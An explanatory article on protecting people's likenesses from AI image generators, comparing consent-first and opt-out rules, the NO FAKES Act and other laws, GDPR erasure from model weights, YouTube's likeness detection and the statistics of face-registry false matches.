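A consent-first rule blocks a face the system doesn't recognise, while an opt-out list allows it, so bad light or sunglasses make a photo of Anna more likely to be blocked. The cousin can also still use her own face, which she would lose under an opt-out list because Anna had opted out. The last row shows that anyone who looks enough like Anna can pass off Anna's photos as her own, and an identical twin would succeed nearly every time. But few people look that much like Anna, and most of them know her.

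This advantage depends on the service recognising that a photo shows a person. OpenAI's 2025 addendum describes a classifier, built mainly to protect children, that detects realistic people in uploads. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, it found 99 per cent of the realistic people but wrongly flagged about 210 of the roughly 2,000 other images, or about one in ten. At these rates, a service that receives a million uploads of people a day would miss 10,000 of them and would turn away many drawings. The classifier also cannot distinguish a real person from a realistic invented one, so a novelist who uploads a picture of a character they generated would be asked for consent as if the character were real.

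### Where a consent-first rule breaks down

A consent-first rule is easiest to apply to uploaded photos. When a user types a name instead, the service has no face to check until the model has made the picture, and a realistic face in that picture is usually invented. To find out whether it belongs to a real person who has not consented, the service has to compare it with a collection of real faces. A consent-first rule therefore still needs a list to cover people the model can draw from their names.

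That list contains the people the model can draw, so it is easier to build than an opt-out list because the provider can compile it from public sources without asking anyone. Including a person also reveals nothing about her wishes. But the list will have gaps, as Cranston found, and a user can describe a famous person without naming her. A professional impersonator could also enrol his own face and produce convincing videos of the star he resembles.

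Group photos are difficult because everyone in them needs to agree. A wedding picture may show eighty guests, but Meta's consent feature allows only two people at a time in a new image. Meta advertises Muse Image for erasing photobombers and restoring old family photos. A strict rule would forbid such edits, since the photobomber has not consented and the grandparents in the family photo may be dead. A service could allow edits that remove a person or repair a picture and refuse those that put someone in a new scene, but it would then have to judge what each edit does as well as whose face it shows.

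OpenAI accepted the uploader's word for family photos. This keeps ordinary uses possible, but a man who wants fake pictures of his former partner can easily lie. A live check like the one the Turkish voice-cloning service uses is stronger, but it would rule out almost every group photo.

News and satire are the strongest reason to allow some depictions without consent. A politician will rarely agree to a sketch that mocks her, so a strict consent rule lets her block it by not replying. An opt-out lets her block it by filling in a form, and people with press officers will do so first. OpenAI's present wording avoids both problems because it depends on whether a picture could pass as authentic. It allows a caricature but not a realistic satirical video, even one with a caption that makes the joke plain, and the caption may be lost when someone reposts the video. A moderator, or more often a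 model, has to judge whether each picture could pass as authentic.

Neither rule covers models that people run at home, or a commercial service that ignores consent, unless a law applies to it. The difference between the rules still matters when there are many services. To keep her face out of twenty services that each offer an opt-out, a person has to hear of all twenty and apply to each, but she would have to do nothing if they all required consent.

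### Who changes a default setting

Much of the dispute over Muse Image was about what happens to people who do nothing, which is most people. Gross and Acquisti (2005), in *Information Revelation and Privacy in Online Social Networks*, studied more than 4,000 Carnegie Mellon students on Facebook, when the site was new and showed profiles widely by default. Only a minimal percentage had changed their privacy settings. The share is probably higher now, after twenty years of privacy scandals, but Muse Image's switches were also harder to know about because Meta had only just applied them to a new use.

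Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, measured the effect of a default more directly. They asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42 per cent ended up as donors, compared with 82 per cent of those who had to opt out and 79 per cent of those who had to choose with no default. The question was hypothetical and took one click to answer, so the default may matter even more for a setting buried in a menu.

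Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 600,000 would not want strangers to generate pictures of them and 400,000 would not mind, and that 5 per cent of each group ever change the default setting. With an opt-out, only 30,000 of the 600,000 who object are protected. If the service must get consent first, all 600,000 are protected, but only 20,000 of the 400,000 who would not mind can appear in other people's pictures.

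The argument for the opt-out is that those 380,000 missing people are a real loss. In 2025, OpenAI's head of model behaviour argued more generally that companies easily imagine the harm a permissive rule could do, but seldom count the jokes, lessons and moments of connection lost under a strict one. Defaults can clearly suppress things people would choose. In the organ-donation experiment, it was the opt-in default that misrepresented what people wanted.

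For private people, though, wrongly blocking a picture is easier to put right than wrongly allowing one. Someone who wants to depict a willing friend can ask her, and Meta's feature sends the request for him. The 570,000 people whom the opt-out failed to protect would not know that anyone had used their faces, and under Meta's July rules they could not have removed the pictures. Sean Astin, SAG-AFTRA's president, called opt-in protocols "the only way to do business". The evidence on defaults supports that view for ordinary users' faces, but the case is weaker for politicians, because an opt-in rule would also block satire of any politician who had not responded. Using a different default for each group would require deciding who is important enough to count as a public figure, which OpenAI had hoped to avoid.

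A service could also set no default and make every user choose before posting, as in the experiment's neutral version. But people without accounts who appear in other people's photos would never be asked, so the service would still need a default for them.

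## The NO FAKES Act and other laws: who must honour an opt-out

OpenAI's rules on likeness changed several times in less than two years, and none applied to any other company. A law could give people a right they can enforce against everyone. The main American proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which OpenAI, SAG-AFTRA and the talent agencies endorsed in their joint statement about Sora. It had not become law by late November 2026. The version before Congress is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as the Judiciary Committee amended it in June.

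### Which replicas the bill covers

The bill gives every person, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A digital replica is a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. It must appear in a picture or recording in which that individual did not appear, or in a real recording that has been fundamentally altered. After a person dies, their heirs hold the right for ten years, and can renew it for up to 70 years after the death if they keep using the likeness publicly.

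Mark could generate a picture of Anna and keep it on his own computer without breaking any rule. Donaldson (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, describes liability for people who produce or distribute a replica, but the Act's text covers only people who make one available to the public. Once Mark posts the picture, he is liable if he knows, or deliberately avoids finding out, that it is an unauthorised replica, even if he labels it as AI-generated.

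Under the bill, a company that publishes an invented face is not liable to Anna if the face resembles her purely by coincidence and she is not publicly known, but coincidence does not excuse the company if the face resembles a star whose likeness has commercial value.

Anna could sue Mark within three years of discovering the picture. A parent can sue on a child's behalf, and a record company can sue over replicas of a singer under exclusive contract to it. The winner receives compensation for actual losses plus the offender's profits, or a fixed sum if that is larger.

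| Who broke the rule | Fixed sum for each unauthorised work | Fixed sum for each tool aimed at particular people |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| An online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Any other company | $25,000 | $25,000 |

A private person can rarely prove a financial loss from a fake picture, so the fixed sums matter most to people like Anna. If she wins, the defendant also pays her lawyers. She still has to find out who posted the picture, but once she has sent the website a valid complaint, a court clerk can order it to identify the uploader.

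### Tools aimed at one person

The bill also covers products and services, but only those aimed at a "specifically identified individual or individuals" without permission. A tool is covered if its maker designed it primarily to produce replicas of such people, it has little other commercial use, or its maker promotes it for that purpose. Supplying a general-purpose tool does not by itself make someone liable for unauthorised replicas that others make with it.

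A LoRA that adds Anna's face to an image model is clearly a forbidden tool. Stable Diffusion is not forbidden, even though it can draw hundreds of celebrities from their names, because that is not its main purpose. Arc2Face and voice-cloning models probably fall outside the rule too, since they copy whichever person the user supplies. The same reasoning would protect an app that puts any uploaded face into a video, unless its maker advertised it with particular people.

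The rule could still matter a great deal for sites such as Civitai, where one user had posted 975 of the "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. At $5,000 per model, someone who posted that many after the law took effect could owe about $4.9 million if every one led to a successful lawsuit. The site would be liable only if it received a complaint and failed to act on it.

### Taking a picture down and keeping it down

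Websites that mainly host material from users must register an agent to receive complaints. Anna's complaint has to identify her, point to the picture and state that she believes in good faith that it is unauthorised and that no exception applies. The website must then remove the picture as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible", but the bill sets no deadline in hours or days. The bill counts as an intellectual property law, so websites could not rely on Section 230, the American law that usually shields them from liability for what users post.

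The website must also use a digital fingerprint to keep later copies of the same picture off its pages. This can be a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. With a hash, the website will detect the picture if Mark posts the same file again, but not if he crops it or saves it again as a JPEG. Websites may choose a more tolerant kind of fingerprint, provided it is "effectively certain" not to confuse two different items.

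Even a tolerant fingerprint would not recognise a newly generated picture of Anna, because it identifies a file or a scene, whereas a face template identifies a person. Anna would therefore have to find and report each new picture, which Mark can make in seconds. The advantage of fingerprints is that the website needs no database of faces. Beyond fingerprint checks, the bill imposes no duty to look for replicas, so face matching like YouTube's remains voluntary.

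The fingerprint rule also has a gap for tools. A website must remove a LoRA of Anna after she complains, but the duty to block later copies covers only works that contain a replica. Somebody could upload the same LoRA the next day, and Anna would have to complain again.

### Satire and the case against fast removal

The bill exempts replicas in genuine news and sports reports, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, along with uses that are "fleeting or negligible". Documentaries and biographical films can also use replicas, unless they give the false impression that the real person took part. No exception covers sexually explicit depictions. The satire exception is broader than OpenAI's current policy, because it can protect a realistic video that some viewers mistake for a real one.

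Supporters want a uniform national right. *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026) reports that the union's open letter supporting the bill had more than 16,000 signatures by mid-June. The union's president, Sean Astin, warned that "unchecked AI can ruin lives". *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (Galindo, 2026) reports that Lourd, who runs CAA, argued in November that the principles of copyright and licensing should extend to AI replicas. Licensing explains much of the agencies' interest, since a performer who can refuse a replica can also license one. For people with no market for their likeness, the bill is valuable for its removal procedure and fixed damages.

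The main objection is that websites will remove lawful speech before any court has considered it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticised the 2025 version for pushing websites towards automatic filters and for making it easy to unmask anonymous speakers. The 2026 version addresses some of this criticism. According to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, the sponsors added a way to contest removals and an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions. Anyone who sends a complaint without considering the exceptions in good faith also owes at least $25,000 to those the complaint harms.

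The procedure still favours the person who complains. Suppose a comedian posts a realistic video mocking a senator, and the senator complains. The complaint needs only an electronic signature, but to contest it the comedian must have a signature witnessed by a notary, give an address and accept that a federal court can hear the case. The website sends all of this to the senator. It must then wait at least 14 days before restoring the video, and it may choose never to restore it.

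The damages also encourage websites to remove videos. If a website is 90 per cent sure that the video is lawful satire and the senator sues, keeping it up carries an expected cost of $2,500 in fixed damages and a one in ten chance of paying the senator's lawyers, while removing it costs almost nothing. The bill limits damages for a website that reasonably believed an item was not a digital replica, but not for one that reasonably believed a replica was satire. Extending the limit to websites that reasonably believed an exception applied would remove some of the pressure without weakening Anna's claim against Mark.

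### A bill that one senator stopped

Sponsors have put forward the NO FAKES Act four times in about three years, counting a 2023 discussion draft (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*). The latest version reached the Senate and the House on 20 May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. S&P Global (2026) reports that Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms backed it. A few senators raised free-speech concerns but expected to resolve them before a full vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

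That vote has not taken place. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on 30 September. One senator can do this when a sponsor asks to pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, the bill's leading Republican sponsor, had long disagreed about how to regulate AI. The bill's broad support in committee suggests that it could pass if Senate leaders gave it time for an ordinary vote.

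### Denmark and the United Kingdom

Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025 as an amendment to copyright law. The draft would let anyone object when somebody publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance, voice or movements without consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after their death. It exempts satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or interests. The government planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026, but parliament could change the date and the wording. Like the American bill, the draft covers publication, so it would not require a developer to change a model.

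British actors want a law too. On 30 November 2026 their union, Equity, publicised an open letter signed by Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Judi Dench and others. Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes*, reported more than 6,000 signatories. In the letter, which appears in Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, they ask for "personality rights" over voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness for performers, politicians and the public. Equity (2026) made a similar call in September.

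British law already bans making or sharing fake intimate images without consent, so the letter goes too far in saying that people currently have no protection. The law does leave a gap for other replicas. A lawyer quoted in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) explained that copying an actor's voice probably infringes someone's rights, but that those rights may belong to a film studio rather than the actor. Equity's plan would give professional performers a property right that they could license, and would let everyone object to unauthorised replicas.

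Including mannerisms and movements would make the British right broader than the American one and harder to enforce. A court can compare two faces, but many people share a way of walking or a turn of phrase, and impressionists copy both. The government has promised a consultation on digital replicas before the end of the year. Equity has also had difficulty getting such protection by contract. Inquisitr reports that the union's proposed agreement with film and television producers covers digital replicas but contains no safeguards for deleting them.

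### The European right to erasure

European data protection law can apply to the model itself. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can require an organisation to erase their personal data in certain cases, for example if the organisation used the data unlawfully, or if they object and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue. The right has exceptions, including freedom of expression, which would help a developer more if the request came from a politician than if it came from Anna. An organisation normally has one month to respond, and can take two more months for complex requests.

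Article 17 applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone, using any means reasonably likely to be used, could extract training data about a person from it or obtain that data through ordinary prompts.

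An image model that draws a celebrity's face when a user types her name would have difficulty passing that test. If the model draws a stranger for Anna's name, she has a much weaker claim that it holds her data. The imitation thresholds that Verma and colleagues measured therefore have some legal relevance, although a regulator would also consider more determined attempts at extraction. An uploaded photo of Anna is data about her, so she could object to what a service does with it, but a generator's ability to copy the photo is not data about her.

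The Board listed unlearning techniques among the measures a developer could use when people complain that a model has memorised their data, but set no standard for how complete the removal must be. It also noted that regulators can order a company to delete an unlawfully trained model. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and gave weight to users' ability to object. The case concerned training, so the court did not decide whether a developer must remove someone from a finished model.

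| Duty | Who must act | Does it reach the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Not publishing unauthorised replicas (NO FAKES Act, Danish draft) | The person or company that publishes them | No |
| Removing reported replicas and blocking copies (NO FAKES Act) | Websites that host them | No |
| Not distributing tools aimed at particular people (NO FAKES Act) | The uploader, and the website after a complaint | Yes, for a LoRA of one person, but not for a general model |
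| Erasing personal data (GDPR) | Whoever decides how to use the data, including a developer | Yes, if the weights contain the person's data |

### A company that publishes open weights

Suppose a company is about to publish the weights of a new image model. Anna has 500 captioned photos online, perhaps enough for the model to draw her when prompted with her name, and she asks the company to leave her out.

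Under the NO FAKES Act, the company could release the model without acting on Anna's request. It could not promote the model as a way to make replicas of particular people, and it would need permission to use realistic fakes of real people in its advertising. If it also ran a public gallery of users' pictures, it would have to handle complaints about them. It would not have to keep a list of people who opted out, erase anyone or check whether an erasure had lasted. If a stranger later trained a LoRA on Anna's photos, she would have to pursue the stranger and the website that hosted the file.

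Under the GDPR, a company that received Anna's request before training would do best to remove her photos from the training data. If the model had already learned her face, the company could edit the weights and check the result against real photos of her. Those photos would be personal data, and face templates computed from them would fall under stricter rules.

A request is much harder to honour after the model has been published, because the company can release a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Article 17 of the GDPR requires an organisation that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell others who use the data that the person wants it erased. This would include companies that built products on the model, but not hobbyists who use it only for personal purposes, because the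 GDPR does not cover such use.

Telling those companies to erase Anna reveals that she objected. If the company released a corrected version without naming her, the others would not know whom to remove from their own fine-tuned copies. Anyone who compared the two versions might also identify her, as Deng and colleagues identified erased objects.

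## YouTube's likeness detection: checking faces against millions of enrolled people

None of the laws above requires a website to look for replicas that nobody has reported. YouTube does so voluntarily for people who enrol their faces. Its likeness detection tool compares the faces in newly uploaded videos with the face template of every enrolled person, which is the one-to-many matching that an opt-out list needs. The tool only covers videos uploaded to YouTube, and it doesn't stop models from generating replicas.

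### Enrolling a face

YouTube built the tool with the talent agency CAA and opened it in stages. According to Rijo's *Likeness detection* (2026), members of YouTube's Partner Program, who can earn money from their videos, got access in October 2025. Some politicians, officials and journalists followed in March 2026, and all creators aged 18 or over in May. The tool is technically only for creators, but a spokesperson said anybody can use it, according to Engadget's *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators*. YouTube still calls the tool experimental, and it is not available in some countries.

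To enrol, Anna would open YouTube Studio, the site where people manage their channels, agree to a biometric search for her face, and submit a government identity document and a short selfie video. Approval can take up to five days. Without the identity check, Mark could enrol Anna's face as his own and see which videos she appears in. YouTube computes her template from the selfie and from images of her face in videos on her own channel. It stores the template, the selfie and her legal name for up to three years after she last signs in, or until she turns the tool off. Critics dispute what else Google may do with enrolment data.

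YouTube scans each new video once and does not scan older ones, so a fake of Anna posted the day before she enrolled would stay up unless she found it herself. The scan has to detect every face in a video, including children's, before it can tell whether any belongs to an enrolled person. YouTube says it immediately discards the data on faces that don't match.

Until recently the tool covered only faces. *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) reported that YouTube planned to add speaking voices before the end of the year. On 4 December the company began rolling out a separate tool that finds AI imitations of singers' voices, according to *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026). That tool is for artists and their representatives, so it does not yet help a private person whose voice a fraudster has cloned.

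### After a match

Matches appear in a list that Anna can sort by number of views or by the size of the uploader's channel. She can ask YouTube to remove a video under its privacy rules, make a copyright complaint if the video reuses her own footage, or archive the match and leave the video up. The list can also include genuine footage, such as a clip from her own channel that someone else has reposted. YouTube will not remove such clips under its privacy rules, so she has to tell real videos from fakes herself.

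A request does not guarantee removal, since YouTube also considers whether a video is parody or satire. Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a likeness claim, which can block a video completely but does not count as a strike against the uploader's channel. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists the grounds on which an uploader can dispute a claim: the person consented, the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, nobody used AI to make or alter it, or, in the case of a false match, the person does not appear in it.

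YouTube has not published how many disputes succeed, how many people have enrolled, how often the tool matches the wrong person or how many fakes it misses. The closest it has come to reporting results is a remark by Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, in Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). Hanif said creators had asked to remove relatively few of the videos because most were "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". That was in March, when most users were professional creators. They may welcome a fan's AI video as publicity, but a woman whose former partner makes fake videos of her would not welcome those.

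### If a generator checked every face

An image service could run a similar search before showing a picture to the user, and withhold it if a face matched someone who had opted out. Templates can be added or deleted without affecting the rest, unlike edits to a model's weights, which interfere with one another. Ten million templates of 512 numbers each fill about 20 gigabytes. The problem is that the search can falsely match a face to someone who has opted out.

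Let $f$ be the false match rate for one comparison and $N$ the number of people enrolled. A face that belongs to none of them avoids a false match with any one person with probability $1-f$. If the comparisons are independent, it avoids a false match with all of them with probability $(1-f)^N$. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

$$P=1-(1-f)^N\approx 1-e^{-fN}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718 and the approximation holds when $f$ is small. With 100 people enrolled and a false match rate of one in 1,000, for example, $0.999^{100}$ is about 0.905, so roughly 9.5 per cent of faces would match somebody.

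The table applies the formula to longer lists. The last column is for a hypothetical service that has ten million people enrolled and makes 100 million pictures a day, each showing one face that belongs to nobody on the list.

| False match rate | 100,000 enrolled | 10 million enrolled | 1 billion enrolled | Wrongful blocks a day, 10 million enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 9.5% | 99.995% | 100% | Nearly 100 million |
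| One in 100 million | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% | 9.5 million |
| One in a billion | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% | 1 million |
| One in 10 billion | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 100,000 |

At a false match rate of one in a million, which is excellent for unlocking a phone, the service would refuse almost every picture of a person. At one in a billion, it would refuse 1 per cent. When $P$ is small, it is very close to $fN$, so if the registry grows tenfold, the false match rate must be ten times lower to keep wrongful blocks at the same level.

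Even at a false-match rate of one in a billion, most blocks would be mistakes. If one picture in 10,000 showed somebody on the list and the matcher detected 90 per cent of those pictures, it would correctly block 9,000 pictures a day and wrongly block about a million. Fewer than one block in a hundred would be correct.

### Faces that match more often than others

The formula assumes that every comparison has the same chance of error and that one false match does not make another more likely. Both assumptions are false, because some faces resemble many others and some resemble very few.

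Suppose ten million people are enrolled, and a tenth of faces have ten times the average false match rate while the rest never falsely match anyone. If the average is one in a million, the service would block only 10 per cent of pictures instead of nearly all of them. If the average is one in a billion, it would block 0.95 per cent, almost the same as the formula's 1 per cent, but it would block only pictures of that tenth of faces, and nearly one in ten of those. The chance of at least one false match cannot exceed $fN$, the sum of the separate chances, however the errors cluster. At an average of one in a billion, that limit is 1 per cent.

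The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures these errors in a continuing test of commercial face recognisers. For searches of a whole list, it uses the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not on the list that return somebody anyway. This rate is the measured counterpart of $P$, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) treats it as depending on both the number of people enrolled and the cut-off.

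### What NIST has found

Face recognition algorithms have become very good at finding a person who is enrolled. In *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides, Grother (2026) describes enrolling his own 2004 portrait alongside 12 million other people and searching for it with ten current algorithms. Photos from as late as 2021, and one from 2014 showing his head in full profile, brought up the old portrait as the top match with a high score. The algorithms failed on a few poor photos. A test of one man's face doesn't give an error rate, but broader tests are also encouraging. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that one of the best algorithms, from the Japanese company NEC, missed 0.15 per cent of the people it should have found.

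False matches can be rare too. One of Grother's comparisons uses a cut-off set to give one false match in 500 searches. If a search at that cut-off covered 12 million people, the formula would put $f$ at about one in six billion. The table's one-in-a-billion row is therefore plausible for good photos, although it is a thousand times stricter than the one in a million that Apple claims for Face ID.

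Generated pictures are harder to match. Grother's conditions for a reliable search include a recent algorithm, a reasonably recent photo, few problems with picture quality and an unmanipulated image. An AI likeness fails the last condition by definition. In the fine-tuning test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, successful likenesses scored no higher against real photos, on average, than a lookalike typically does. A cut-off low enough to catch such likenesses would match Anna with a great many strangers, because almost everyone has lookalikes in a list of ten million. Copies made from an uploaded photo often score much higher, so a strict cut-off would still catch many of them.

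The averages also conceal large differences between groups. At the cut-off meant to give one false match in 500 searches, Grother reports a false match rate of one in 16 for women born in East Asia and about one in 1,300 for men born in Eastern Europe. If those rates held for a picture service, it would wrongly block 62,500 of every million pictures of East Asian women and about 770 per million of East European men.

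Much of this comes from resemblance within groups. In a one-to-one test of a single algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, two men born in Poland matched falsely about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two born in Vietnam about once in 1,600. A Polish and a Ghanaian man matched falsely about once in a million. The risk to a Vietnamese user therefore depends mainly on how many other Vietnamese people have enrolled, not on the total. As more people in Vietnam joined a registry, wrongful blocks would rise much faster for users there than for the average user.

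Raising the cut-off for everyone until the worst-affected group had an acceptable false-match rate would make the matcher miss more fakes of everybody. A separate cut-off for each group would avoid that, but the service would have to guess each person's sex and origin from a picture, and it would treat people on the border between groups inconsistently.

### Twins, children and small faces

Grother traces the high-scoring false matches in a search of 12 million police photos to two causes: the same person enrolled under two identities, and twins or siblings. NIST (2022) examined in a separate report whether algorithms can tell twins apart. About 0.7 per cent of Americans are identical twins and 2.4 per cent are fraternal. A registry of ten million typical Americans would include about 70,000 identical twins, and for many of them the other twin might not have opted out. No match-score cut-off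 can reliably tell identical twins apart, so one twin's opt-out would also prevent the other from using their own face.

Templates also go out of date, especially for the young. In a test with 1.6 million people enrolled, a Clearview AI algorithm failed to find 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men who had enrolled as young teenagers and were photographed again ten years later. It was most accurate for people between 30 and 60. YouTube avoids much of the problem by admitting only adults, but that excludes children, whom parents might most want to protect. A registry that included children would need new photos every few years.

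Very small faces cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that comparing a face only 32 pixels by 24 can give a high similarity score for two different people, and that false matches become more common when a head is turned away. A generated picture of a football crowd may contain hundreds of tiny faces. If a service compared 200 faces with ten million enrolled people, at a false match rate of one in a billion per comparison, it would have an 86 per cent chance of wrongly blocking the picture, even before allowing for the higher error rate of tiny faces. The service would do better to ignore any face too small for a viewer to recognise.

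### Room for invented faces

Most people in generated pictures are invented, but a registry would restrict them too. Each enrolment blocks a region of the embedding space containing every face that the matcher would mistake for the enrolled person's. If each region holds a share $f$ of the faces a generator produces, and the $N$ regions are scattered at random, a new face falls outside all of them with probability $(1-f)^N$.

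With ten million people enrolled and a false match rate of one in a million, only about one invented face in 22,000 would match nobody enrolled. A service that made a new picture every second until one passed would need about six hours per portrait. At a false match rate of one in a billion, 99 per cent of faces would pass on the first attempt. If all eight billion people in the world enrolled, only one face in 3,000 would pass at that rate, and 45 per cent would pass at one in ten billion.

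In *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models*, Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross (2023) estimated an upper limit on how many different people a generator can draw. They divided the size of the region of the embedding space that all of a generator's faces occupy by the size of the region that a recogniser would accept as one person. For StyleGAN3, a generator that invents faces, the limit was 1.43 million people at a false match rate of one in 1,000, about 18,000 at one in 100 and 562 at one in ten. For DCFace, which can draw the same invented person several times, it was 11,900 at one in 1,000.

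These limits are too generous for a registry, because they count how many faces would fit if they were perfectly spaced, and real people's faces are not. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, a random face would have a 63 per cent chance of matching somebody in a list of only 1,000 people, far short of 1.43 million. The gap between StyleGAN3 and DCFace also shows that a generator with little variety would run out of faces that match nobody on the list sooner. However, a registry would use a much stricter cut-off than one in 1,000, which would leave room for more faces.

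The faces still free to generate would not be representative of humanity either. People who look like many others would rarely appear in generated pictures. A novelist illustrating a story set in a country where millions had enrolled would have more pictures refused than one whose story was set in a country where few had.

There is little reason to accept that drawback for invented faces. A user who typed "a nurse smiling" and got someone resembling Anna was not trying to depict her, and most viewers would not connect the picture with her. The NO FAKES Act would not hold a company liable for a purely coincidental resemblance to a private person. A service could search the full registry only when a user uploads a face, and compare other pictures with a short list of people the model can depict from a text prompt.

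### Repairing the errors

If a prompt contains a name, the service can limit its search to enrolled people with that name. If 50 enrolled people share the name, a false match rate of one in a million gives a one in 20,000 chance of a wrongful block. This shortcut doesn't work for photos uploaded without a name, which are the main danger for private people.

For uploads, the most useful second check is a one-to-one comparison between the user's face and the uploaded photo, so the number of people enrolled does not matter. If the matcher mistakes Ben's photo for one of Anna, Ben can take a live selfie to show that the photo is of him, and the service can let him use it. Anna's identical twin could use the same check to keep using her own face, but she could also pass off Anna's photos as hers. The check does not help with a photo of Ben's late grandfather, or of a friend who is not there to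 take a selfie.

A second recogniser made by another company could also review each match, but it would make many of the same mistakes, because the people falsely matched look like the face in the picture. Suppose the first recogniser has a false match rate of one in a million, so that an average face falsely matches ten of the ten million people enrolled. If the second wrongly accepted one in 1,000 of those matches, only 1 per cent of faces would still have a false match. If the resemblance raised that rate to one in ten, 63 per cent of faces would still have one.

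Human reviewers would struggle with the number of matches and the difficulty of comparing faces. Checking a million matches a day at 30 seconds each would take over 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Grother considers algorithms far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, particularly when the people are tired, untrained or short of time. Any false matches that reviewers saw would also be of faces similar enough for the algorithm to confuse. Police in Michigan and New Jersey arrested Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks after false face-search matches, which human review is supposed to catch.

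Grother thinks people may do better than algorithms at recognising faces they know well and at telling siblings or twins apart. YouTube's design uses this advantage by having Anna, who knows her own face well, review her matches. Her workload depends on how many faces YouTube scans and on the false match rate, but not on how many other people enrol. If YouTube scanned 20 million faces a day with a false match rate of one in a million, she would get 20 false matches a day. At one in 100 million, she would get one every five days and could dismiss it in seconds.

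A generator could not copy this arrangement, because a picture that a user has just made is private, while most YouTube videos are already public when Anna sees them. Sending her every possible match would show her strangers' private pictures, nearly all of them of other people. Users would also have to wait for her decision. On YouTube, a false match does the uploader no harm unless she acts on it. A website that publishes pictures can therefore tolerate a much less accurate matcher than a service that makes them.

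## The Human Consent Registry and the hazard of a database of faces

YouTube's list of enrolled faces works only on YouTube. Someone who wants no AI company to depict her would have to find and enrol with each one, unless the companies all consulted a shared registry. On 23 June 2026 RSL Media, a nonprofit co-founded by the actor Cate Blanchett, opened such a registry, the Human Consent Registry, to the public. The nonprofit has since renamed itself the Human Consent Foundation.

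### What people register

Registration is free. According to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness*, people in the United States and the European Union fill in a form with their name, their profession and something that identifies them, such as a website or social media account. They then choose to prohibit AI systems from using their identity, allow it with terms, or allow it without terms. The terms can include permission, credit, payment or limits, according to the Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity*. Each person receives a Human Consent ID, which AI systems can look up.

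The choice covers a person's name, image, voice, movement and other personal attributes. RSL Media said in its launch announcement, *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026), that it would add creative works, fictional characters and trademarks later. People with an agent, manager or union can send requests through that representative.

The announcement also requires people to verify their identity, but does not explain how. If a name and a social media account were enough, Mark could register as Anna with a convincing fake account. If the check used her passport and a selfie, somebody would have to handle copies of both.

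### Who consults it

The registry extends Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets websites publish terms for AI use in a form software can read. Web crawlers find the terms through robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what crawlers may collect. In The Verge's *Rsl media human consent standard* (2026), co-founder Eckart Walther explained that the older standard usually applies to content at a specific address, while the new one applies to a person's identity wherever it appears. Anna's choice would therefore, in principle, cover her photo on a friend's website even if the friend had posted no notice, but the crawler would first have to recognise her in it.

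No company has to check the registry. Blanchett's answer to this objection, quoted by Henning in *Cate Blanchett launches AI ‘consent’ tool in Parliament*, is that "every standard starts somewhere". The Human Consent Foundation's home page lists as supporters ten people from film, the talent agency CAA and the Music Artists Coalition, but no AI developer. It does not give the number of registrations. In the launch announcement, the co-chief executive of Flawless, which makes AI tools for filmmakers, praised the registry but did not promise to consult it.

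The registry may still help people in court. Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that an entry documents what a person wanted, although it creates no new right to sue. If the NO FAKES Act became law, a company's failure to check the registry could count as evidence that it knowingly ignored someone's rights, though this would matter little to a developer that only releases model weights.

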